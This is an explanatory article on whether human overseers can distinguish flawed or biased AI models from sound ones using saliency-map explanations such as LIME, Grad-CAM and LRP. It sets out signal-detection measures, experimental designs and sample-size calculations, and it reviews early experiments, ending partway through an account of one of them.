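# Can human overseers see the differences between AI models that explanations are meant to show?

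## What does it mean for an overseer to perceive a difference through an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. It exists largely because of neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a name through millions of small calculations that nobody can follow by reading them. The field often produces explanation visualizations, which are pictures or displays meant to show what a model relied on for an output. Their intended readers include overseers, the people who must approve, reject, compare or flag a model or its outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. An overseer who cannot tell how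 a model reaches its outputs can judge it by little except its track record.

An auditor might have to compare two face-recognition models without access to their training pictures. One learned from a balanced set of faces. The other learned from pictures in which dark-skinned people always faced the camera, so it would probably do worse when a dark-skinned person turns their head. The auditor sees two copies of a face, each overlaid with a heatmap of the areas that influenced one model's output, and must say which heatmap came from the fair model. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, gave 40 people 32 comparisons each, much like this one, and the participants did not reliably pick out the fair model.

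### How a saliency map comes about

The auditor's heatmaps are saliency maps, visual explanations that show how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. There are many ways to compute them, and "mattered" means something slightly different in each.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's output without access to its internals. To explain the score for an image, it divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's score from which patches are present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest weights make up the explanation.

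Grad-CAM uses a network's internal layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for image networks that contain layers of grids, each grid recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and works out how strongly a small change in each grid would change the score for a class, such as "dog". It adds the grids together, weighted by those strengths, and drops any negative values, so the map marks only evidence in favour of the class. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the software must stretch it over the whole photograph.

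The face-recognition maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, a unit's share is divided among the units that fed into it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same down to the pixels. Pixels with a positive share are evidence for the output, and those with a negative share are evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so the same model can have more than one LRP map.

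All of these maps can show a viewer where in the image the model found something it used, but not what the model did with it, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their own method fails if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. Head pose may be a similar problem for the auditor, because it is a property of the whole face, and a model's weakness with turned heads need not be tied to any particular region of pixels.

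### Five links between the model and the verdict

For the auditor to answer correctly, and for the right reason, five things have to hold:

1. The models differ in the respect that matters.
2. The explanations computed from them differ too.
3. The display shows that difference.
4. The viewer notices it.
5. The viewer draws the right conclusion from it.

Psychologists have described trust in AI in a similar way. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of how people assess a system's trustworthiness. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), their assessment is accurate only if a cue is relevant and available, and they detect it and use it properly. The first two conditions depend on the system and the last two on the person. The chain above divides the system's part into more steps, because a computation can preserve a difference that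 is then lost in the picture made from it.

Each link can fail while the others hold. First, the models may not differ in what the auditor cares about. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) adapted several vision networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Some of the networks performed well mainly because they tracked image quality. Even among the other good predictors, networks with different designs produced different explanation maps. An auditor could see that difference plainly and would err only by concluding that one of the networks must be worse.

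The opposite failure, in which different models produce the same explanation, is better known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, still showed no change, while Grad-CAM's maps did change. LRP, the auditor's method, did less well in a similar test on another network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the LRP map still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Such tests don't settle which method is best, since *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends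 on the data. But when two models' explanations are identical, neither a different display nor more training will help a viewer use them to tell the models apart.

Sometimes the numbers in an explanation contain a difference that the display leaves out. Adebayo and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel over a series of scaled versions of the image. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against. Agreement between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the signs were kept, although the maps still looked alike when the signs were ignored. One common way of drawing a saliency map shows only the absolute values, so a viewer can't recover the signs.

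Colouring positive and negative pixels differently restores the signs, though a viewer may still overlook them. Adebayo and colleagues drew such maps for a network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. Many colours had flipped, but the outline of the digit still dominated the picture. They thought an analyst could well mistake the map for a legitimate one, but did not test this on other viewers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that some numerical measures in their results separated maps that looked very similar.

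The last step is to draw a conclusion from what the explanation shows. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler et al., 2020) includes an LRP map for a photograph that the network had correctly labelled "train". The map clearly marks the lines below the train in red. The paper suggests that the network may have learned to recognise trains by the rails. If so, it might report a train on an empty track. A less suspicious viewer could notice the same red lines and conclude that the network had found the train.

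### Noticing, interpreting and liking

Discrimination is noticing that two explanations differ, whatever the difference means, and interpretation is drawing the right conclusion about the models from that difference. An auditor might discriminate perfectly but interpret wrongly, by correctly sorting a hundred heatmaps into two piles, one for each model, and then labelling the piles the wrong way round. An overseer who is consistently wrong is therefore responding to something real in the maps, unlike one who is guessing. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) makes a finer division, into perceiving an explanation's visual elements, comprehending its structure, and interpreting what it implies about the model. Its example of failure at the perceptual stage is a heatmap in overlapping pastels, such as yellow on white.

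Liking an explanation is different from both of these. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers visualizations made for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object each visualization depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% with Deconvolution, an older method, although Selvaraju and colleagues considered the Guided Backpropagation pictures more attractive. People may also approve of a map because it agrees with them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), which concerns highlighted words rather than images, participants rated highlights made by humans above those from Integrated Gradients, but only when the answer being explained was correct. The researchers admit that they too had favored maps that marked the words they would have marked themselves. A flawed model should produce maps that look wrong, so a preference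 for maps that look right doesn't reliably show whether a map is faithful.

Trust and a feeling of understanding are also poor substitutes for perceiving a difference. Müller's review found that saliency maps often raised people's reported trust in an AI without improving their joint performance with it. Labarta and colleagues asked 455 crowd workers to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. The workers were right 51.4% of the time, close to guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. A questionnaire on whether they found the heatmaps clear would have given encouraging results despite their poor accuracy.

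### What the overseer has to decide

The face-recognition auditor is choosing between two models. This is in some ways the easiest of an overseer's tasks, because the auditor can see both sets of maps and only has to say which model is better, not whether either is good enough. This task comes up when a developer has several candidate models and distrusts the accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that scored higher than another on the usual test data but was much worse, because it relied on words from message headers that had nothing to do with the subject.

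More often there is one model, and the question is whether to deploy it. The overseer then has to compare its maps with their own idea of what a sound model's maps would look like. This worked for Selvaraju and colleagues, who trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from Grad-CAM maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. But they were specialists inspecting a network they had built themselves, and a heatmap can mark hair. An outside auditor looking for a pose bias would be inspecting someone else's network for something a heatmap can't mark.

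The remaining task is to judge a single output, such as a match, a diagnosis or a rejected application. Langer and colleagues treat oversight mainly as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs. An overseer can't do this by judging the model alone, because a good model makes some mistakes and a biased one may be right most of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed.

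Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence for success at another. Müller separates studies in which people had to work out something about the AI, such as whether its prediction was correct, from those in which they used its help to classify an image. When saliency maps helped people answer questions about the AI, its prediction was usually wrong. The maps helped less often with classifying images, and when they did, the prediction was usually right.

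### Why a science of thresholds fits the question

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. A classic question is how much heavier a weight must be before a person can feel the difference. The experimenter varies the stimulus in known steps, repeatedly asks a simple question with a right answer, and records how often people get it right. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues for using this approach in research on explanations. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "interpretable", so it is more practical to measure what people can do with the material they are shown.

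The auditor's problem suits this because the experimenter knows which model is biased and can mark each answer correct or incorrect, whatever the viewer feels about the map. With enough answers, the experimenter can also separate a person's ability to tell the two cases apart, which psychologists call sensitivity (d′), from a tendency to favor one answer, which they call the criterion.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, tried the approach with 62 crowd workers. The workers saw photographs of angry or happy faces with most of the pixels hidden. Saliency maps determined which pixels appeared first, and the visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60%. The steps grew larger, following the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. With 6% of the pixels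 visible, workers named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 answers and otherwise chose "I don't know". At 60% they always named one. With 6% to 15% visible, workers were almost twice as likely to name an emotion when Guided Backpropagation had selected the pixels as when a plain gradient map had. Scores computed without human viewers did not rank the methods consistently and were a poor guide to how useful an explanation was to people.

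Biessmann and Refiano measured how well people recognise an emotion through a mask made from one model's maps, which is a different task from telling two models apart. To apply their method to the auditor, an experimenter would have to vary the models. The experimenter could train a series of models on increasingly skewed sets of faces and find out how skewed the training set has to be before people looking at the heatmaps begin to answer correctly.

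## How is the ability to tell two models apart measured?

Suppose an experimenter trains 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones. Two overseers study heatmaps from all 200 and flag the models they believe are flawed. Overseer A flags 70 of the flawed models and 60 of the sound ones, while overseer B flags 55 and 45. Each judges 110 models correctly, or 55%. But in an audit, A would catch more flawed models than B and also send more sound ones back to their developers.

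The percentage doesn't show whether A sees more in the heatmaps or just flags more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. Electrical engineers developed it in the early 1950s. In a typical experiment of the time, people listened to noise and said whether it contained a faint tone. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) complain in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* that many psychologists with such data still only count right and wrong answers.

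### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory treats an overseer's impression of a model as a single number, the amount of evidence that the model is flawed. Nobody can observe this number directly. It varies even among equally sound models, because the photographs, the heatmaps and the overseer's attention vary. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from sound models follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the evidence from flawed models follows another with the same spread but a higher average. The overseer picks a cut-off and flags every model whose evidence exceeds it.

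If evidence is measured in standard deviations and the average for sound models is set at zero, the average for flawed models is d′, the distance between the two bell curves. The hit rate H is the share of flawed models that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound models flagged. Each rate is the part of the corresponding curve that lies above the cut-off k.

To turn these shares back into distances, statisticians use z(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The cut-off lies k above the average for sound models, which makes z(F) equal to −k. It lies k − d′ above the average for flawed models, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes the cut-off and leaves the sensitivity:

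d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Adding them gives d′ − 2k. Half of that, with the sign reversed, is k − d′/2, the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the two curves. This is the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the overseer flags readily, and a positive c means that the overseer needs a lot of evidence before flagging.

For overseer A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is 0.27 and c is −0.39. For overseer B, z(0.55) is 0.126 and z(0.45) is −0.126, so d′ is 0.25 and c is 0. The two are almost equally poor at telling flawed models from sound ones. Düvel and Kopiez cite a rule of thumb for such tasks in which a d′ below 0.74 is small and one above 1.81 is large. Telling A to be stricter would change which mistakes A makes, but not how well A can tell the models apart. A's low cut-off for flagging models makes sense if releasing a flawed model does far more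 harm than rechecking a sound one.

An overseer who flags sound models more often than flawed ones has a negative d′. If d′ stays negative over many answers, this indicates that the overseer sees a real difference but interprets it backwards. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to a count of zero, or subtract half from a full count, so that no false alarms among 100 sound models becomes a rate of 0.005.

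### The ROC curve, and when the spreads differ

H and F describe an overseer at one cut-off. As the cut-off moves from very high to very low, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For an overseer who guesses, the curve is the diagonal. Overseers A and B lie on nearly the same curve, just above the diagonal. The area under an ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed model gives more evidence than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.57 for A and B.

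An experimenter can trace the curve by asking for ratings from "surely sound" to "surely flawed" instead of a yes or no. Each boundary between adjacent ratings then serves as a cut-off.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from flawed models is spread as widely as the evidence from sound ones. This may well be wrong, because some flawed models may have glaring faults while others have faults that barely alter their heatmaps. Suppose the evidence from flawed models averages 1 and has twice the spread of the evidence from sound ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, an overseer flags 60% of the flawed models and 31% of the sound ones, so d′ is 0.75. With a cut-off of 1.5, the overseer flags 40% and 7%, so d′ is 1.25. The change in cut-off alone raises d′, even though the overseer is no better at telling the models apart.

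A plot of z(H) against z(F) shows whether the spreads are equal. Equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1, but the slope in this example is 0.5, so the spreads are unequal. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on equal spreads, so it is the safer summary when ratings are available.

### What each task asks of the viewer

Flagging models one at a time is a yes-no task. Experimenters can also use other tasks, and what they can conclude from a correct answer depends on the task.

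| Task | Question to the viewer | Correct by guessing | What a correct answer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | Is this model flawed? | 50% if half are flawed | Interpretation |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Which of these two models is flawed? | 50% | Discrimination and interpretation |
| Same-different | Do these heatmaps come from the same model? | 50% if half do | Discrimination |
| ABX | Does heatmap X come from model A or model B? | 50% | Discrimination |
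| Lineup of 20 | Which heatmap is the most different? | 5% | Discrimination |

In two-alternative forced choice, the viewer compares the evidence from two models and picks the one with more. No cut-off comes into it. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′, but its spread is √2, because both amounts vary. The flawed model therefore wins when a bell curve with average d′ and spread √2 comes out above zero. Working back from the proportion correct gives

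d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A viewer with a d′ of 1 is right about 76% of the time in this forced-choice task, according to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*. The same viewer would be right 69% of the time in a yes-no task with an unbiased cut-off. Overseer B, who is right 55% of the time in the yes-no task, would be right about 57% of the time in the forced-choice task. So percentages from the two tasks aren't comparable. A researcher who used the yes-no formula on forced-choice answers would overstate d′ by 41%.

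Researchers also disagree about what counts as two-alternative forced choice. In *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research*, Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a yes-no question about a single display, since the viewer has two possible answers. Düvel and Kopiez call this incorrect because the term requires that the viewer see both kinds of item on every trial. Their usage is better here, because a viewer who sees only one item can answer "flawed" every time, which lets a shifted criterion affect the results again.

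Düvel and Kopiez also advise choosing the task that most resembles the real situation. An overseer who must approve or reject a single model is doing a yes-no task, and a forced-choice experiment would overestimate how well that person will do. Forced choice is the better test for an auditor who must choose between two models.

Same-different questions don't require the viewer to know what a flaw looks like. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that these questions also leave less room for personal strategy than questions about similarity. They were developing LPIPS, a computed measure of how alike two images look to people. For most of their 484,000 human judgments, people saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original.

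Zhang and colleagues called this choice "cognitively penetrable", because people can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to judge. One person may attend to colour and another to sharpness, and neither is wrong. They therefore ran a second test, in which people saw one patch for a second, nothing for a quarter of a second, then another patch for a second, and said whether the two were the same. That question has one correct answer, and viewers know what would make it correct. Computed measures that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.93). Both tests are still used as benchmarks, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

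When an auditor asks viewers which of two heatmaps is more like the heatmap of a model known to be fair, the viewers can choose what to compare. One may compare where the red areas are, and another how much red there is.

Same-different answers still depend on each viewer's criterion, which is how large a difference they require before answering "different". Zhang and colleagues showed each person 40 check pairs, 32 of them identical and 8 with heavy noise on one patch. Viewers called 70% of the check pairs "same", so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs "different", an error that can be detected only by including identical pairs.

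d′ is also harder to calculate from same-different answers, because the result depends on how viewers reach them. In *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) showed 54 students two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and asked whether they moved in the same direction. The directions were either the same or 4 or 8 degrees apart. A viewer could sort each cloud into one of the two possible directions and then check whether the labels matched. Or the viewer could answer "different" whenever the two directions seemed far enough apart. The second strategy fitted the students' ratings better, though no strategy fitted them closely.

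The value of d′ depends considerably on how the viewer decides whether a pair differs. Take a viewer who answers "different" for 75% of the pairs that differ and 25% of those that don't. If the viewer sorts each item into a category and compares the two labels, d′ is about 2.1. If the viewer judges how far apart the two items are, it is about 2.6. The yes-no formula would give 1.35.

In an ABX task, participants see or hear items A and B, then X, and say which of the two X matches. *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley* used faces from a series in which one face gradually turns into another. Each pair appeared four times, so that each face came first twice and was the correct answer twice. Participants who notice no difference have to guess, and *Discrimination of 2D wall textures by passive echolocation*, which used sounds, instructed them to do so.

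With heatmaps, what the test measures depends on whether X shows the same photograph as A and B. If it does, X is an exact copy of one of them, and the viewer can match the pictures using any visible difference, even one unrelated to how the models decide. If X shows a new photograph, the viewer has to notice something characteristic of each model and recognise it again. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but the viewer still doesn't have to know which model is fair.

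Giving the same people two tasks with the same heatmaps can help show why they fail. If they score 90% in ABX but 50% when asked which model is flawed, they see a difference but don't know what it means. If they score 50% in both, either they can't see the difference or the heatmaps don't contain one. People's answers aren't enough to tell which, so researchers need an ideal observer, a mathematical model of a viewer that uses all the information in the display.

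### Hiding the real display in a lineup

Statisticians have a related problem when they look for patterns in graphs. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) points out that people almost always see a pattern in a single plot, so statisticians need to check whether chance alone would produce a similar one. The paper cites a published analysis in which researchers saw separate groups of genes in a plot although the groups did not differ.

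The lineup protocol, named after the police lineup, guards against this. The statistician simulates datasets without the pattern in question, plots them to make, for example, 19 null plots, and places the real plot among these at random. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. A person who guesses will pick the real plot 1 time in 20. In an example in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 observers picked the real plot, compared with the 3 or 4 expected on average from guessing (p = 0.0077).

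For the face-recognition audit, viewers could be shown 20 heatmaps of the same photograph. Nineteen would be null displays, from networks trained on balanced faces, each from a different random starting point, and one would come from the biased network. To be picked out, the biased network's heatmap would have to differ from the others by more than they differ from one another. A same-different test can't establish that, since any two networks are likely to produce slightly different heatmaps.

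Viewers don't need to understand heatmaps or know what kind of flaw to look for. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, regard this as a main strength of lineups, because a question about a specific quantity also tests people's grasp of the concept and brings in their prior beliefs. Researchers can also use lineups to compare designs. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) describes showing the same data in different renderings and checking which one lets more observers find the real plot. This method could also compare two ways of colouring a heatmap.

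Mason and colleagues also caution that noise sometimes forms a striking pattern, so viewers may pick a null plot even when the pattern in the real one is visible. Viewers could likewise pick a sound network because one of its heatmaps looks odd. A lineup also gives viewers 19 normal examples, while an overseer with a single model usually has none for comparison.

### How large does the difference have to be?

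All these tasks can use a fixed pair of models. If the experimenter varies how much the models differ, the share of correct answers traces a curve called the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give a common form of it. With S for the S-shaped part of the curve, it is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · S(x; α, β)

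Here x is the size of the difference and ψ is the proportion of correct answers. The guess rate γ is 1/m when the viewer chooses among m items, so it is 0.5 in two-alternative forced choice. The lapse rate λ is the chance of a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the stimulus, such as the viewer looking away. S rises from 0 to 1, where α sets the location of the rise and β sets its steepness.

The just-noticeable difference is the value of x at which a forced-choice curve reaches a set level, often 75%. With a lapse rate of 2%, the curve runs from 50% to 98%, and the usual threshold is the halfway point, 74%.

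Elliott and colleagues describe several ways to find the threshold. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses a range of differences in advance and shows them in random order, which takes many trials but yields the whole curve. A staircase needs fewer trials to find a threshold because it adjusts the difference based on the viewer's answers. In one experiment they describe, people chose which of two scatterplots had the higher correlation. The next two correlations were closer together after a correct answer and further apart after a wrong one.

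The size of the difference between two models can be defined in several ways, whereas its meaning is obvious for two weights. One measure is how skewed the set of training faces was. Experimenters can control this easily, but a mild skew may not change a network's behaviour at all, and chance differences between training runs may hide the effect of a larger skew. They would therefore need several networks at each level of skew.

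The difference in behaviour is closer to what an auditor cares about. An example is the gap between the two models' error rates for dark-skinned people who turn their heads. A regulator could compare a threshold in these units with the largest acceptable gap. If people begin to see the bias only when the gap reaches 20 percentage points, heatmaps do not protect against a gap of 10.

Researchers could also use the numerical distance between the heatmaps, which suits a study of perception. But a large distance may be harmless, as it was among the good predictors in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study.

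There may be no threshold on any of these scales. If a heatmap can't show a bias about head pose, viewers' accuracy will stay near 50% however biased the model becomes. If viewers mistake the biased model for the fair one, their accuracy will fall below 50% as the bias grows. An experimenter who assumes that accuracy rises with bias could report a large just-noticeable difference in the first case, where none exists.

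### An early experiment with explanations

Biessmann and Refiano used a similar series of steps to compare explanation methods in their 2019 experiment with masked faces, varying the share of visible pixels. Each worker saw ten photographs at all ten steps under each of three methods (plain gradient maps, LRP and Guided Backpropagation), for a total of 300 images.

The differences between methods were clearest with about 15% of the pixels visible. Workers were most accurate when Guided Backpropagation had selected the pixels, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. Once more than 45% of the pixels were visible, workers reliably recognised the emotion with any method. Answers took longest at around 15%, which Biessmann and Refiano attribute to mental effort. Plain gradients, the worst method for people, sometimes worked best when the network itself classified the same masked photographs.

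The human ranking is clear, but it mixes sensitivity (how well workers could see the emotion) with criterion (how willing they were to guess). Accuracy fell as low as 20% in a task with only two emotions, so an "I don't know" evidently counted as wrong. Workers gave that answer least often with Guided Backpropagation. If they were more willing to guess with those images, they would have scored higher without seeing the emotion any better.

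Another result fits this reading. When the network was wrong about a face, workers tended to make the same mistake more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to copy a model's errors. But with only two emotions to choose from, any wrong answer about such a face matches the network's mistake, and people who guess more will give more wrong answers. Requiring workers to choose an emotion every time would have helped distinguish these accounts.

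The order of the steps is another weakness. The pixels always appeared from fewest to most, as in psychologists' method of limits. Elliott and colleagues warn that viewers get used to such a sequence and begin to answer in anticipation. Biessmann and Refiano themselves note that people who had settled on an emotion kept clicking the same button.

The ranking may also have little to do with understanding the network. The network was right on about 59% of 114 photographs. Because 69 of them showed happy faces, answering "happy" every time would have scored 61%. Guided Backpropagation, the method that helped people most, failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomized weights. The pixels it highlights may make a face easy to read whether or not the network has learned anything about emotions.

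### Designing a fair test

All of these measures require knowing which model is flawed. Experimenters usually ensure this by building the flaw into a model, for example by skewing its training data. They then have to check that the flaw took hold. If the network trained on a skewed set of faces recognises turned heads as well as the other network does, the question of which is fairer has no correct answer. Testing with flaws found in real products would be more realistic, but nobody could be sure that the supposedly sound models had no flaws of their own.

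People can also be right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Someone who sees a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" knows that the model is wrong without looking at a heatmap. A control group should therefore do the same task without explanations. A second group can see random heatmaps, or heatmaps that belong to other photographs, because a coloured overlay may just make people look more carefully. If this second group does as well as the people with real heatmaps, the content of the heatmaps isn't what helps.

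In a forced-choice test, a viewer's preference for one side can distort the score. Someone who always picks the left-hand heatmap scores 50% if the flawed model is on the left in half the trials, but 60% if it is there in 60% of them. Putting the flawed model on each side equally often prevents this inflation, but the preference can still lower the score of a viewer who can tell the models apart. A viewer with a d′ of 1 and a strong preference for the left might be right 92% of the time when the flawed model is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. That averages 71%, compared with 76% without the preference.

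The experimenter can still recover the true sensitivity by counting "left" answers as hits when the flawed model is on the left and as false alarms when it is on the right. The yes-no formula then gives 1.41, and dividing by √2 gives 1. Similar problems arise when the items are shown one after the other. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that several kinds of bias have been found in such experiments.

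Balancing which side of the screen each model appears on can't remove a consistent preference for how one model's explanations look. If people like crisp heatmaps and the flawed model happens to produce them, people will choose that model on either side. The experimenter needs several pairs of models, with the crisper heatmaps coming from the flawed model in some pairs and from the sound model in others.

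Online experiments also need attention checks, because without them a result near 50% might only show that people were clicking without looking. Zhang and colleagues mixed in comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a patch with a little noise against one with a lot. About 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

### How many answers are enough?

Overseer A's 200 answers are enough to show that A flags readily, but too few to show that A can tell the two models apart. The 95% margin of error is about 0.18 for c and 0.36 for d′, so although A's measured d′ is 0.27, the true value could easily be zero.

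Small effects take a lot of data, as a calculation for two-alternative forced choice shows. If everyone guesses, the proportion correct in n trials varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as better than guessing if it is at least 1.96 of these standard deviations above 0.50. Now suppose people are really right 55% of the time. Their results vary around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.497/√n. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, which researchers call 80% power, 0.55 must lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above the pass mark. The gap of 0.05 has to cover both distances:

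0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / √n

This gives an n of about 780. Telling 60% from 50% takes only about 194 trials, while telling 51.4% from 50% takes about 10,000.

These figures assume that the 50% accuracy is known in advance. If it has to be measured in a control group instead, telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,565 answers in each group, or four times as many in total.

Yes-no answers need a different test. If people judge a flawed and a sound model for each photograph, at separate moments, Düvel and Kopiez recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which people flagged exactly one of the two models. It compares how often they flagged the flawed model with how often they flagged the sound one. If a viewer flags only the flawed model in 30% of pairs and only the sound one in 20%, which is close to what overseer B would do, Düvel and Kopiez put the number of pairs needed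 at 305 to 326, depending on the method of calculation.

Those numbers are for a one-sided test, which looks only for people who do better than guessing. Düvel and Kopiez prefer it because they want to rule out people who have the categories reversed. That preference seems mistaken in research on oversight, because an experiment should be able to detect an overseer who reliably approves the worse model.

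All these calculations also assume that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person aren't. Some people understand what the heatmaps show and are right most of the time, while others misread them and are wrong most of the time. If each person were always right or always wrong, 32 answers from one person would contain no more information than one. More generally, if each person gives m answers and r is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the equivalent number of independent answers is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r.

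An experiment the size of the one by Rodrigues and colleagues, with 40 people making 32 comparisons each, produces 1,280 answers. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, those 1,280 carry as much information as about 500 independent answers. The experiment could then reliably detect only an accuracy of about 56% or more, whereas 1,280 independent answers would be enough to detect 55%. Recruiting more people helps more than giving the same people more trials.

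Photographs, like participants, should be treated as a sample. A flaw may be easy to see in some heatmaps and invisible in others, so a result from a few photographs may not hold for the rest. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if an analysis treats only the participants as a sample, its conclusions may be valid only for the images tested. Some researchers run one analysis across people and another across images. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this still produces too many false positives, and the proper solution is a single analysis that allows for both kinds of variation.

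*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 items. This advice is for experiments on reaction times to words, so it is only a rough guide for choices between heatmaps. Biessmann and Refiano had 62 people but only ten photographs.

The models in an experiment are a sample, just as the people and photographs are. An experimenter who trains one fair network and one biased network, and shows their heatmaps for hundreds of photographs to hundreds of people, can measure precisely how well people tell those two networks apart. The result may not hold for other networks, because another biased network trained on the same faces from a different starting point might produce heatmaps that are much easier or harder to read.

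## Can people pick the better or fairer of two models from its explanations?

People did well in the first experiments on this question, which Ribeiro and colleagues ran for their 2016 paper on LIME and Selvaraju and colleagues ran to test Grad-CAM. Both recruited crowd workers rather than specialists. Later experiments used less obvious flaws or added control groups, and their results were much weaker. In the experiment most like an audit for bias, people leaned towards a biased model.

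### Two early successes

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers on internet newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They trained the first on the original posts and the second on posts from which they had removed many of the words that wouldn't help classify religious writing elsewhere. On other posts from the same newsgroups, the first classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages about religion, which the researchers used to represent real-world data, the second did better, at 69.0% against 57.3%.

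Each participant saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side. Each explanation listed up to six words that had the most weight in the classifier's output. Participants then chose which algorithm would perform better in the real world, so guessing would be right half the time. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% chose the cleaned classifier in the most successful version. If each person made a single choice, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%, and the forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about 1.7.

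Selvaraju and colleagues compared AlexNet and VGG-16, two image networks they had trained further on the same photographs of everyday objects. VGG-16 was more accurate, scoring about 79 out of 100 on a standard measure, against 69 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so that workers couldn't judge the networks by their labels. They showed 54 workers a visualization from each network and asked them to rate how reliable the networks were relative to each other, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable).

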